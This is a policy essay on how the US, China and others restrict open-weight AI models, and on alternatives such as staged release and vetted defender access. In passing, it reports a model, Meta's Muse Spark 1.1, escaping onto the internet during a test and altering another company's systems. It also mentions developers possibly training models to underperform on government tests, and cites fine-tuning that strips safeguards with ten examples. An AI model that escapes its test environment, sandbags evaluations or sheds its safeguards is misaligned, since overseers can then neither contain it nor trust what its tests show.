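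By July, China's government was considering restrictions of its own. On 16 October, two ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under certain conditions. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

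The prohibited category includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems. The restricted category, which companies can still export if they follow the rules, includes designs for some advanced AI chips, voice recognition that identifies speakers, and certain techniques for processing information with AI. An analyst quoted in the newspaper summarised the scheme as a ban on exporting "core" large models and a restriction on exporting "important" ones. A developer might find it hard to tell from those words which category its next model would fall into.

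China's draft covers the overseas deployment of some models but exempts hosted access, so foreign customers could keep using a model that runs in China. Lutnick's order, by contrast, treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. China's approach protects the technology while letting its companies keep selling the service. It also keeps foreign users dependent on a host that the Chinese government can control.

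Technologies already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers are also exempt. This protects people who use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, but its effect on unreleased models is less clear. If publishing weights for the first time counts as an export, a developer might need permission to publish, even though publishing would make its model exempt. If it does not count, a company could avoid the controls by publishing everything, which would defeat their purpose. The final text or the officials who apply it will have to settle this.

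In July Xi Jinping, China's leader, had called for openness in AI, and his government has long described the technology as a public good for all humanity. The draft is compatible with that position for published models. It also fits a practical motive for openness. A product director at Zhipu said in 2025 that Chinese companies had to be open for now if they wanted people abroad to use their models. That reason will weaken as the companies become better known, and the draft would let the government close later models without formally abandoning openness.

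The catalogue dates from 2001, and the ministry presents the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. The draft was open for public comment when it appeared and was not yet binding. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every AI service for the public in China must already pass a security assessment and register before launch, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025.

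### How the three decisions compare

| Question | Order of 12 June | July threats against Moonshot | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | A minister appointed by an elected president | Officials appointed by the same president | Two ministries of a one-party state |
| On what authority? | An Act of Congress, read very broadly | Existing powers over sanctions and exports | An export catalogue in use since 2001 |
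| With what public reasons? | Almost none; Bloomberg published the letter four days later | An accusation of distillation, made on social media | A published draft and a ministry statement |
| After hearing whom? | Amazon and Anthropic, but not users | Companies, through letters and lobbying | Anyone who sends a comment, at least formally |
| With what appeal or reversal? | The courts, though negotiation ended it first | The courts, if officials act | The ministries can revise it; courts answer to the ruling party |

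China's draft is a restriction without democratic authority, even if its content turns out to be sensible. The ministries published the text before it took effect and invited objections, which on paper is a better procedure than the June order followed. But the ministries can ignore every comment, and Chinese citizens cannot vote the government out, form an opposition party or rely on an independent court.

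American officials behaved less openly, but others could hold them to account. Legion, a legal technology company that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued eleven days after the order, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. Within five weeks members of Congress were questioning Kessler, who said the order had not gone through the interdepartmental review that licence applications normally get. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies.

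These checks came too late to affect the June order, because the department had withdrawn it a week after Legion sued, but they matter more for the next order. The American order came from a democratic government, but hardly anyone outside a few offices had any influence on it, and the foreigners it named had the least.

### The case for speed and secrecy

Executive action can be fast and secret, which helps when a dangerous model is already in use. If a bypass of the model's safeguards gives thousands of people a working cyber weapon, a public consultation would tell more people about it. Hearings and draft rules take months, and the harm could happen in days. Some secrecy is also reasonable in testing. If the NSA published its tests of hacking ability, attackers might learn from them, and developers could train their models to do badly on them.

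A mistaken order against a hosted model is also fairly easy to correct. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks, whereas nobody could have undone a serious attack on a bank or a power grid. Even critics accept part of this reasoning. Graylin and Rosenwasser grant that controls on a model like Mythos could be justifiable if its safeguards failed, and Conner thinks Congress should perhaps give the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute.

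Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether an order is justified or vindictive. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February over military use of its models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted from spite, because Amazon's report existed and Anthropic did change its safeguards. But the government could have addressed the suspicion by publishing its evidence.

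A federal judge, Rita Lin, has since upheld a similar complaint. On 27 August she struck down the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her ruling that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish and retaliate. Conner gives a hypothetical example of how the Trump administration could abuse secret rules. It could name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, as a trusted partner with access to the latest models before an election.

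Unpredictable orders also reduce trust abroad. The day after Anthropic switched off its models, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a response to the order. Zhipu must have been preparing the release already, but the order may have influenced the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of the use of its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have had other causes, such as price, but a foreign hospital or ministry now has a concrete reason to keep a model it can run itself.

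Most of these objections concern secrecy, and an official can act quickly without keeping the reasons secret for long. Lutnick could have stopped the models on a Friday evening and published his evidence the following week, once Anthropic had blocked the bypass. Mayer Brown notes that export law already has a temporary category for new technologies. The department could use that category to publish the abilities it is worried about and apply the same control to every developer. An emergency can justify a few days of silence about a particular flaw, but it does not explain why a seven-page framework dated 31 July was still secret in November.

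Speed also matters less for open weights than for hosted models, because an order is useful mainly before the weights are published, and there is often some warning of that. Moonshot announced the release date for K3's weights more than a week ahead, which gave AISI and CAISI time to test the model. A government with public rules and testers ready could have used that time to request a delay and explain why. The two American officials had no such rules to follow, and they posted threats during that time.

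## What one country's restriction can and cannot reach

Suppose a legislature, after a fair process, forbids publishing or distributing the weights of models that can break into well-defended networks. The law binds people and companies in that country, and some foreign companies that do business there. But people elsewhere may already have such weights or be training similar models. The law also affects people abroad who had no say in it.

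### Where a state can act

A state can enforce a restriction at what Khawam calls chokepoints, meaning steps that many users depend on and few companies control. There are five obvious candidates:

| Point of control | Before publication | Once copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Forbid or delay publication | Punish the developer; restrict its next model |
| Model-sharing site | Forbid it to accept the file | Make it delete the page |
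| Cloud provider | Require it to guard a developer's weights | Forbid it to host the model, or to serve certain customers |
| Business user | Little | Forbid it to use the model, or refuse it public contracts |
| Chips | Limit who can train a model | Limit who can run a large model at speed |

A country can best control a model through its developer while the developer has the only copy, but it loses this advantage within hours of the model's publication. A person with a one-gigabit connection can download even a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro in a little over six hours.

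The US Commerce Department accepted this limit in January 2025, in the Biden-era rule on model weights that the Trump administration later dropped. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted any whose weights were already public. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* links the exemption to the fact that nobody can contain a model's spread once it is published. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

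A model-sharing site can delete a model's page in minutes, which would stop most casual downloads from that site. But Alibaba runs a similar site in China, ModelScope, and a file-sharing network has no owner whom a government could order to remove the model.

Hosts are a stronger point of control, because few people can run a very large model themselves. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). That would have affected most American users of Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) also argues that the firms that provide access are often the best place to apply rules. This is a good reason to require hosts to watch for misuse but a poor reason to ban them from hosting, because a ban would remove the most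 closely supervised way of using an open model and leave attackers' private servers running.

Moonshot kept some power over hosts too. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company, which could refuse, perhaps under pressure from Beijing. But if a host went ahead anyway, Moonshot might have to enforce the licence in a foreign court.

Governments can most easily restrict their own use of a model. Sharma points out that every limit Congress has enacted works through public purchasing, including a December 2025 defence law that gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Such rules protect the organisations that would otherwise have used the model, but they don't stop an attacker from using it against them.

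Chips are physical, scarce and expensive, so officials can track them much better than they can track files. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This may slow the training of new Chinese models, but it hardly affects a criminal who needs only one server to run an existing one.

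Smugglers also get chips past export restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, or over 600 eight-chip servers. That is too few to train a frontier model, but enough to run copies of an existing one for a great many users.

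Once a model is public, nearly all of these measures work best on people who obey the law. They may still reduce misuse a little, because some attackers use whatever is easiest to get. The essay *Responsibility follows control* recommends a separate rule for each actor, aimed at the decisions that actor controls, and recommends blocking a release only if such rules could not prevent a serious danger in time. This seems right for most models, but if a model could help start a pandemic, the rules on users would come too late, and of the five actors only the developer could have prevented the harm.

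### Leaks and imitations

Restrictions can fail even when the developer wants them to work. LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after Meta gave them to approved users, which Seger and colleagues call predictable. Every approved user had a complete copy, so one careless or rebellious user was enough to cause a leak. If 1,000 people have a file and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or about 99%. With ten people, it is about 5%.

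In the other case, Google Research published a paper on a technique for cloning styles in AI-generated art, but withheld the code because malicious people might use such images to mislead viewers. In 11 days, one person reproduced the technique without any leaked code, made it work with Stable Diffusion and published the result. Withholding the code achieved very little because the paper explained the method well enough and Stability AI had already given everyone a model to apply it to.

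That case is a poor guide to how quickly someone could imitate a frontier model, because the technique was added to an existing model, whereas a new frontier model needs a large data centre and months of training. Still, a restriction in one country is effective only until a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, and AISI's estimates of the capability lag suggest this takes months, not years.

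The delay that a restriction buys depends on who would have published next. Suppose that an American company could publish a model with some dangerous ability in January, a Chinese company in June and a French one in October:

| Countries that forbid publication | When anyone can download the ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | January | None |
| United States | June | 5 months |
| United States and China | October | 9 months |
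| China and France | January | None |

The last row is close to the American position in late 2026, except that China was ahead. When Amazon published Ergo in December, people could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. Forbidding Amazon to publish Ergo would have taken away the best American open-weight model without delaying attackers' access to the best one overall. A Chinese ban on publishing K3.1 Pro would have made much more difference. That could easily change if an American company decided to publish a stronger model.

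Just Security makes a similar point about export controls, which may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation around the world. The extra time can be worthwhile if people use it. Five months would be enough for Mozilla to shorten the delay in its updates, but probably not for a hospital to replace its old scanners.

### What American courts might allow

An American restriction also has to survive First Amendment challenges. If weights are not speech, the government can restrict them fairly freely. If they are, the outcome depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction is the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, the restriction need only serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

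Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, bases his argument on the difference between source code, which people can read, and weights, which only machines use. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against transmitting dangerous weights would target what they do rather than what they express. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

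On the other side, a different Lawfare article contends that large language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. It concedes that this is contestable. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, bases his case for protection on a model's outputs instead of its weights. He argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails.

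Barthold's argument is strongest against a government that restricts a model because it dislikes the model's opinions. Officials who banned a Chinese model for repeating Beijing's view of Taiwan would be restricting ideas, but they could say its opinions were irrelevant if they restricted it because it could write working attacks on hospital software. A government that wants its restriction to survive in court therefore has a good reason to justify it with test results and not mention propaganda.

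The cases on computer code support the same conclusion, but they settle less than people on either side tend to suggest. Bernstein, the student who wanted to publish his encryption program, also won in a federal appeals court in 1999. But the court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before they did. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court considered DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The judges held that code is speech, but they applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted the program, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

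DeCSS also shows how little such a victory may achieve. The film studios won in New York, but people all over the world still had the program. In 2003, a Norwegian court acquitted Jon Johansen, who had helped to release it as a teenager in Norway.

A licensing scheme raises a separate problem, because the government would be deciding before publication. Vagle wants First Amendment protections in any such scheme, and the Supreme Court set out the best-known ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. Applied to model weights, they would work roughly like this:

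1. The agency has a short, fixed period in which to test the model. The developer must wait during this time.
2. At the end of the period, the agency must either approve publication or go to court to stop it.
3. In court, the agency has to prove that the restriction is justified. The developer does not have to prove that the model is safe.
4. The judge decides quickly.

These rules suit open weights quite well, since they allow a brief delay before an irreversible release. They would also have changed the balance of power in June, when Lutnick's letter made Anthropic withdraw its models first and negotiate afterwards. Under *Freedman*, the government would have had to bring its evidence to a judge. But that evidence may itself be dangerous to publish. A judge can examine it in private, with help from technical experts, but the public then has to trust their judgment without seeing the evidence.

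A ban on downloading foreign models would be harder to defend than a limit on publishing new ones. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the Post Office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Model weights differ from pamphlets, but an American who wants a Chinese model could argue from the same right to receive information. Sharma thinks a true download ban may not be lawful, which would help explain why Congress has restricted only what the government buys.

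### People who are affected but cannot vote

These rights do not help most people affected by an American restriction. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and foreigners cannot vote out the officials who restrict a model.

This is unfair under what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A town that wants to dam a river, for example, should consult the farmers downstream, even if they live across a border. Seger and colleagues' appeal to the interests of "those who will be impacted" leads towards this principle, since model weights that anyone can download may affect people anywhere.

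The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is attractive but very hard to apply. A frontier model may affect almost everybody, so the principle seems to require a world vote on each release. By the same reasoning, it would require world votes on American interest rates and Chinese coal plants. It is also partly circular, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Releasing a model affects the victims of attackers who use it, while withholding it affects the hospitals that would have run it. Organisers would have to invite everyone whom any option might affect, which again means nearly everyone.

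Stakes also differ. A university whose research depends on a model has more to lose than someone who might try it one evening, so equal votes seem unfair. But if votes depend on stakes, whoever measures the stakes would have much of the power. It is also unclear who could represent people in a dictatorship, since someone like Gladstein's dissident would hardly want her government to vote on her behalf.

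One alternative gives a say only to the people whom a law binds. This keeps the electorate manageable, but it leaves out people abroad whom the law affects. American developers would have a say over an American ban on publishing weights, but an Indonesian university that relies on their models would not, because the ban doesn't bind it. This alternative also gives nobody a say over a company's decision to publish, since a release doesn't bind anyone.

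A modest version of the all-affected principle is more practical. Voters in each country would keep the decision, but their officials would have to seek evidence from people abroad, explain how they had weighed those people's interests, and harm them no more than necessary. The chip rule of November 2026 seems to fall short of this standard. It added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on. The Commerce Department released the text on 16 November and brought it into force three days later. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying users with American headquarters, so a Brazilian company may need a licence for chips that an American company in São Paulo can get without one. A defender of the rule could say that longer notice would have let smugglers stock up, but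 that doesn't explain why a company's nationality should matter more than its record.

The principle does not favour openness over restriction. A hospital in Argentina has as little say when Moonshot publishes a model that criminals can use to attack it as when the US government restricts a model the hospital uses.

### National projects and the models beneath them

The Sovereign AI Index shows how much governments rely on other countries' weights. It comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and counts 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Chavez (2026), who helped compile the index, reports in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that 50 of the projects are large language models and 40 of these disclose how they were made. Nineteen adapted an existing open-weight model, 17 trained a model from scratch,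 and four did both. So 23 of the 40, or 58%, depend at least partly on weights that someone else published.

Those 23 projects made 36 disclosed uses of a base model, because some of them used several. All but one came from five families:

| Base model | Developer | Uses in national projects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
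| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile have national models built from Llama. If the United States had forbidden Meta to publish Llama's weights, each country would have needed another base model, a much larger budget or a foreign host. American firms supplied the base model in nearly two-thirds of cases, so American voters had far more influence over these projects than, say, Greek voters had over Meta.

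The count covers announcements only up to January 2026, before Kimi K3 and the other strong Chinese models of summer 2026, and it doesn't measure how many people use each project. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, warns of a significant gap between countries' ambitions and their ability to carry them out. Some of the 50 projects may never matter much. But the governments are also suppliers, since 43 of the 50 projects have released weights in some form or announced that they will. A rule that made it risky to publish weights could therefore affect Swiss and Indian developers as well as Meta.

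Companies can stop releasing open models without a government order. After internal safety reviews, Meta's AI chief said its Muse Spark model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. These decisions have the same effect in Jakarta as an export control would, and people there have no more say in them.

### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

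Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights may shift risk instead of reducing it. If people lose access to good models and get no supervised alternative, he expects some to use unofficial copies, some to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to turn to providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. He thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would let regulators see more of this activity, although people who want to avoid oversight would still do so.

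His evidence is suggestive but indirect. The smuggling case concerns chips. He also cites a 2025 survey by Gartner, a research company, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore bans at work, but not what they would do if developers stopped publishing weights, because employees can easily open a forbidden chatbot but can't download a model that was never published.

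Gomes's warning that restrictions push use out of sight is much stronger against bans on hosting models that are already public than against limits on publishing new ones. Nobody supervises an open-weight model running on a private machine, so a restriction cannot push that use out of sight. Customers of hosts that keep logs could move out of sight if a ban on hosting made them run the model themselves or buy access from a less careful company abroad.

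He also points out that closed models share one of the main weaknesses of open ones, which is that fine-tuning can remove their safeguards. In an experiment he cites, researchers broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. Restricting weights would not prevent this, although a host can inspect the examples that customers upload.

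The argument about inequality is better supported. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of the cloud regions with such chips, and all other countries together had 52. The gap in computing power is wider, with about three-quarters of the total in the United States and about 15% in China. Most governments cannot train a competitive model, so one of their few ways to have their own AI system is to take a published model, shrink it and run it on ordinary servers.

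Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. He cautions that this is the cost of using a finished model, while the computing power for advanced training keeps concentrating, and that cheap hosted access still sends a country's data abroad. He is right on both points, but the falling cost also makes old weights more useful. A health ministry that can run last year's model on modest machines loses less by waiting for this year's than it would have when running any model was expensive. Restricting a few frontier models would therefore widen the gap between countries somewhat, but far less than a general ban on open weights would.

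### Dependence on the next free model

Free weights can also create dependence. Sharma compares Chinese open-weight models with the telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to developing countries on generous credit. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in financing for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei, another Chinese company. Replacing such equipment is expensive. The United States first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, and the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion.

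Sharma recognises that weights are different, because no supplier can switch off a downloaded model. Its users still depend on others for resources such as chips, cloud services and trained engineers, and above all for the next version. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure, so the episode showed both Chinese and American influence.

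This warning is mainly about the future. Sharma calls the dependence shallow for now, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is still free to leave. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately mixed American and Chinese bases. If that mixing stopped, and local engineers learned to work with only one family of models, leaving would become much harder. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, raises the same concern about Europe, where uncritical adoption of Chinese weights would replace one dependency with another.

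Sharma would have the United States compete with Chinese models by offering good open models together with affordable computing power and financing. Sharma does not conclude that governments should ban Chinese models. Countries adopt them because they are cheap and give some control, and a ban would leave those reasons in place. The proposal only partly answers Gomes, who is right that a country with no open weights has fewer choices. But as Sharma points out, a country with only one supplier of them may not keep those choices for long.

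China's draft export controls are a concrete example of this danger. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that October, treats them as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long-standing support for openness, and considers what this would mean for other countries' AI sovereignty. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes a calmer view, arguing that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but showing that it can. If it did, the article adds, start-ups and research institutions abroad could suffer even more than the Chinese industry.

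The Chinese government itself may not have decided which reading is right. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's July speech in favour of openness also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and that Chinese regulations on generative AI give development and security equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government has not yet chosen a balance between the two. Four of the national projects that Chavez counts adopted Qwen in 2025, two in Thailand and one each in the United Arab Emirates and Uganda. Their governments can keep the versions they have, but they have no vote on whether Alibaba may publish the next one.

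Each restriction also gives other countries a reason to distrust their suppliers. NTIA warned in 2024 that restricting American model weights, or making them widely available, might lead some states to restrict open systems themselves. Stanford FSI reports that after the order of 12 June, foreign discussion centred on Washington's "kill switch" rather than on what the models could do. It also found that debates about AI sovereignty had mostly been about dependence and economic control rather than catastrophic risks. American officials who justify a restriction only by its effect on American security are unlikely to persuade people with those concerns.

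Other governments can reduce their exposure by saving copies of models, using several base models, or training their own, as Switzerland and Spain have done. Stanford FSI suggests that middle powers could also pool their purchasing to support an alternative to American and Chinese systems, though they would struggle to agree and Washington might oppose it. How much protection they need depends on the work. A saved model may translate official letters well for years, but an agency that defends a power grid against attackers who use the newest models will need a more recent one.

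## Arrangements between open release and closure

Governments and developers have several options between publishing a model's weights for everyone and keeping the model to themselves. They can widen access gradually, admit some users first, delay release, test the model, or change what the published model can do. The options differ in who decides and in whether outsiders ever get the weights.

| Arrangement | Who usually decides | Do outsiders get the weights? |
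|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Developer | Perhaps, at the last stage |
| Hosted access with research rights | Developer, or an outside panel | Rarely |
| Approved access for defenders | Developer | No |
| Publication after a delay | Developer, or a legislature | Yes, later |
| Release tied to test results | Tester or minister | If the model passes |
| Safer training | Developer | Yes, without some abilities |
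| Public computing or public models | Legislature and a public body | Yes, if the public body publishes them |

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer tests a model internally, gives it to a few partners, hosts it for the public, and publishes the weights last. The developer watches for misuse and accidents at each stage and can stop before the next. People who wait for the last stage get every benefit of open weights, including private use.

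The hosted stage gives problems time to surface while the developer can still act on them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts that a testing company's configuration error let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it began offering the model through its API. If Meta had published the weights in July, anyone who wanted a copy would have had one before the public learned of the incident. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of a later version.

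Staged release fails when the stages are too short to learn from, as Moonshot's twelve days probably were, or when nobody has decided what would stop the next stage. *Beyond the Binary* therefore recommends that developers prepare a staged-release plan in advance. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would test its planned open-weight model against its own safety framework, then postponed the release, citing safety concerns. But the framework was voluntary and nobody outside the company supervised the decision, so OpenAI could have gone ahead anyway.

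In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) proposes that the law set the order in which groups get access to a model, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Sexton also wants every decision to block or release a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Publishing the weights needs the most evidence because it is the only stage that nobody can reverse.

### Hosted access with extra rights for researchers

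A developer can let researchers do most of the work that needs a model's weights while keeping the weights in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *Beyond the Binary* recommends this approach. For some models, it also proposes letting approved researchers download the weights under security rules, as the American database dbGaP and UK Biobank do with genetic and health data. Downloads are much riskier than sandboxes, because any approved user could leak the file.

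NTIA recommended in 2024 that the American government help independent researchers get access to certain closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes requiring access for auditors and for red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. An outside panel could choose the researchers so that the developer could not exclude its critics. The panel could also let the researchers publish their findings after the developer has had a few weeks to respond.

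This would preserve most of the scientific benefit of open weights, but it would not help a hospital that wants to run the model privately, and nobody could repeat a study after the developer retired the model. *Position* (2025) suggests requiring frontier laboratories to publish small "analog" models, which anyone could study without approval. However, a small model may lack the ability that researchers most need to understand.

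### Approved access for defenders and other qualified users

Anthropic and OpenAI both give approved defenders more access to their models than the public gets, but they initially chose those defenders in different ways. In April 2026, Anthropic let roughly 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search software for flaws. In June, it added about 150 more from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic chose the organisations based on how much damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that in most cases an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

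OpenAI let people seek access on their own initiative by meeting set conditions. It opened its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Those who do more to prove that they are defenders can ask for more permissive models, including a version of GPT-5.4 trained for security work. The company said it did not think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) presented the two programmes as different responses to similar risks.

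OpenAI's method is fairer to small firms, though a private company still sets the conditions. The method is also more likely to admit an attacker. If one approved member in 1,000 is a criminal with convincing documents, a programme with 200 members will probably have none, while one with 5,000 will have about five. The host can at least close these criminals' accounts when it notices them.

Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 partners were at most 0.2% of that number. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, complained that the programme's exclusivity kept the model's abilities from most defenders. In October Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invites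 security professionals to apply for one of three levels of access, while Anthropic's models for the general public block most cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants need a paid account, which a volunteer who maintains free software may not have.

Approved users get help with defence, but they may have to give up some privacy. OpenAI warns that it may limit the use of its most permissive models under "zero data retention", which means it keeps no record of requests. A company in Hugging Face's position might then have to let the provider keep a log containing the company's own access keys. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) says that the firm's own field needs open weights for work on data that must stay on site. In July it also described local open weights as the only reliable way to do some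 authorised security testing, because hosts refused it even with written permission. Programmes like Anthropic's may have reduced the problem of refusals since then, but they have not reduced the need to keep some data on site.

The people who depend on the protected systems have no part in choosing who gets access. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, argue that workers and watchdogs need a say in these decisions. As a modest start, companies could publish their criteria, explain refusals, and let an outside body hear appeals.

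### What waiting is worth

Tests and delays postpone the benefits of a release, so they have to prevent enough harm to justify the wait. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth 100, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and causes a loss of L. Releasing them now is worth 100 − 0.1L on average.

Suppose also that a perfect test would delay the release and reduce its value by 10, to 90. The model has a nine in ten chance of passing. If it fails, the developer holds it back and gains nothing. Testing first therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81, which is higher than that of releasing now if L exceeds 190.

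A test that detects nothing is worth 90 − 0.1L, which is always 10 less than releasing now. Real tests fall between this and a perfect test. If a test catches a fraction d of dangerous models and never stops a safe one, it beats immediate release when L exceeds 90 + 100/d. This threshold is 290 for a test that catches half of dangerous models and 1,090 for one that catches a tenth.

| Loss if dangerous (L) | Release now | Perfect test | Test that catches half | Test that detects nothing |
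|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 81 | 80.5 | 80 |
| 190 | 81 | 81 | 76 | 71 |
| 290 | 71 | 81 | 71 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 81 | 35.5 | −10 |
| 2,000 | −100 | 81 | −14.5 | −110 |

The bottom row matters most for pandemics and other catastrophes. When L is 2,000, using the test that catches half of dangerous models is better than using no test, but worse than never releasing the model, which is worth 0. A model that passes this test still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous, which is too high when the possible loss is so large. A mediocre test can therefore justify publishing a model that might cause moderate harm, but not one that might cause a disaster.

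False alarms also reduce a test's value, from 81 to 64.8 if an otherwise perfect test wrongly stops one safe model in five. L must then exceed 352 for the test to be worth running.

The example also shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose the developer instead hosts the model and can withdraw it after a tenth of the damage. Ignoring the benefits lost by withdrawing it, releasing now is worth 100 − 0.01L, and the perfect test is better only if L exceeds 1,900. Nobody can recall published weights, so for them the same test is worthwhile when the possible loss is only a tenth as large.

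In practice nobody knows L or the 10%, and the party that estimates them may have an interest in the answer. A developer that collects much of the 100 and bears little of L will want to release models that the public would want to test first. L should include only the harm that the release adds, so it shrinks if people can already download an equally dangerous model.

### Publishing the weights after a delay

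Even without a test, a delay can help if defenders use the time. In the example, if waiting reduces the benefit by 10 and lets defenders halve the loss, a delayed release is worth 90 − 0.05L, which is more than immediate release when L exceeds 200. The developer would give the model to defenders first, let them find and repair flaws, and publish the weights on a set date.

Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview followed the first two steps, although the company has no plan to publish the weights. Anthropic wrote that by June, checking flaws, telling the people responsible and installing the repairs had come to take longer than finding the flaws. A delay that ends when defenders have found the flaws is therefore too short.

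Other developers may also cut the delay short. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI compared to Mythos 5. This was only one company, but its release left defenders who had planned around the forecast with slightly less time than the shortest estimate.

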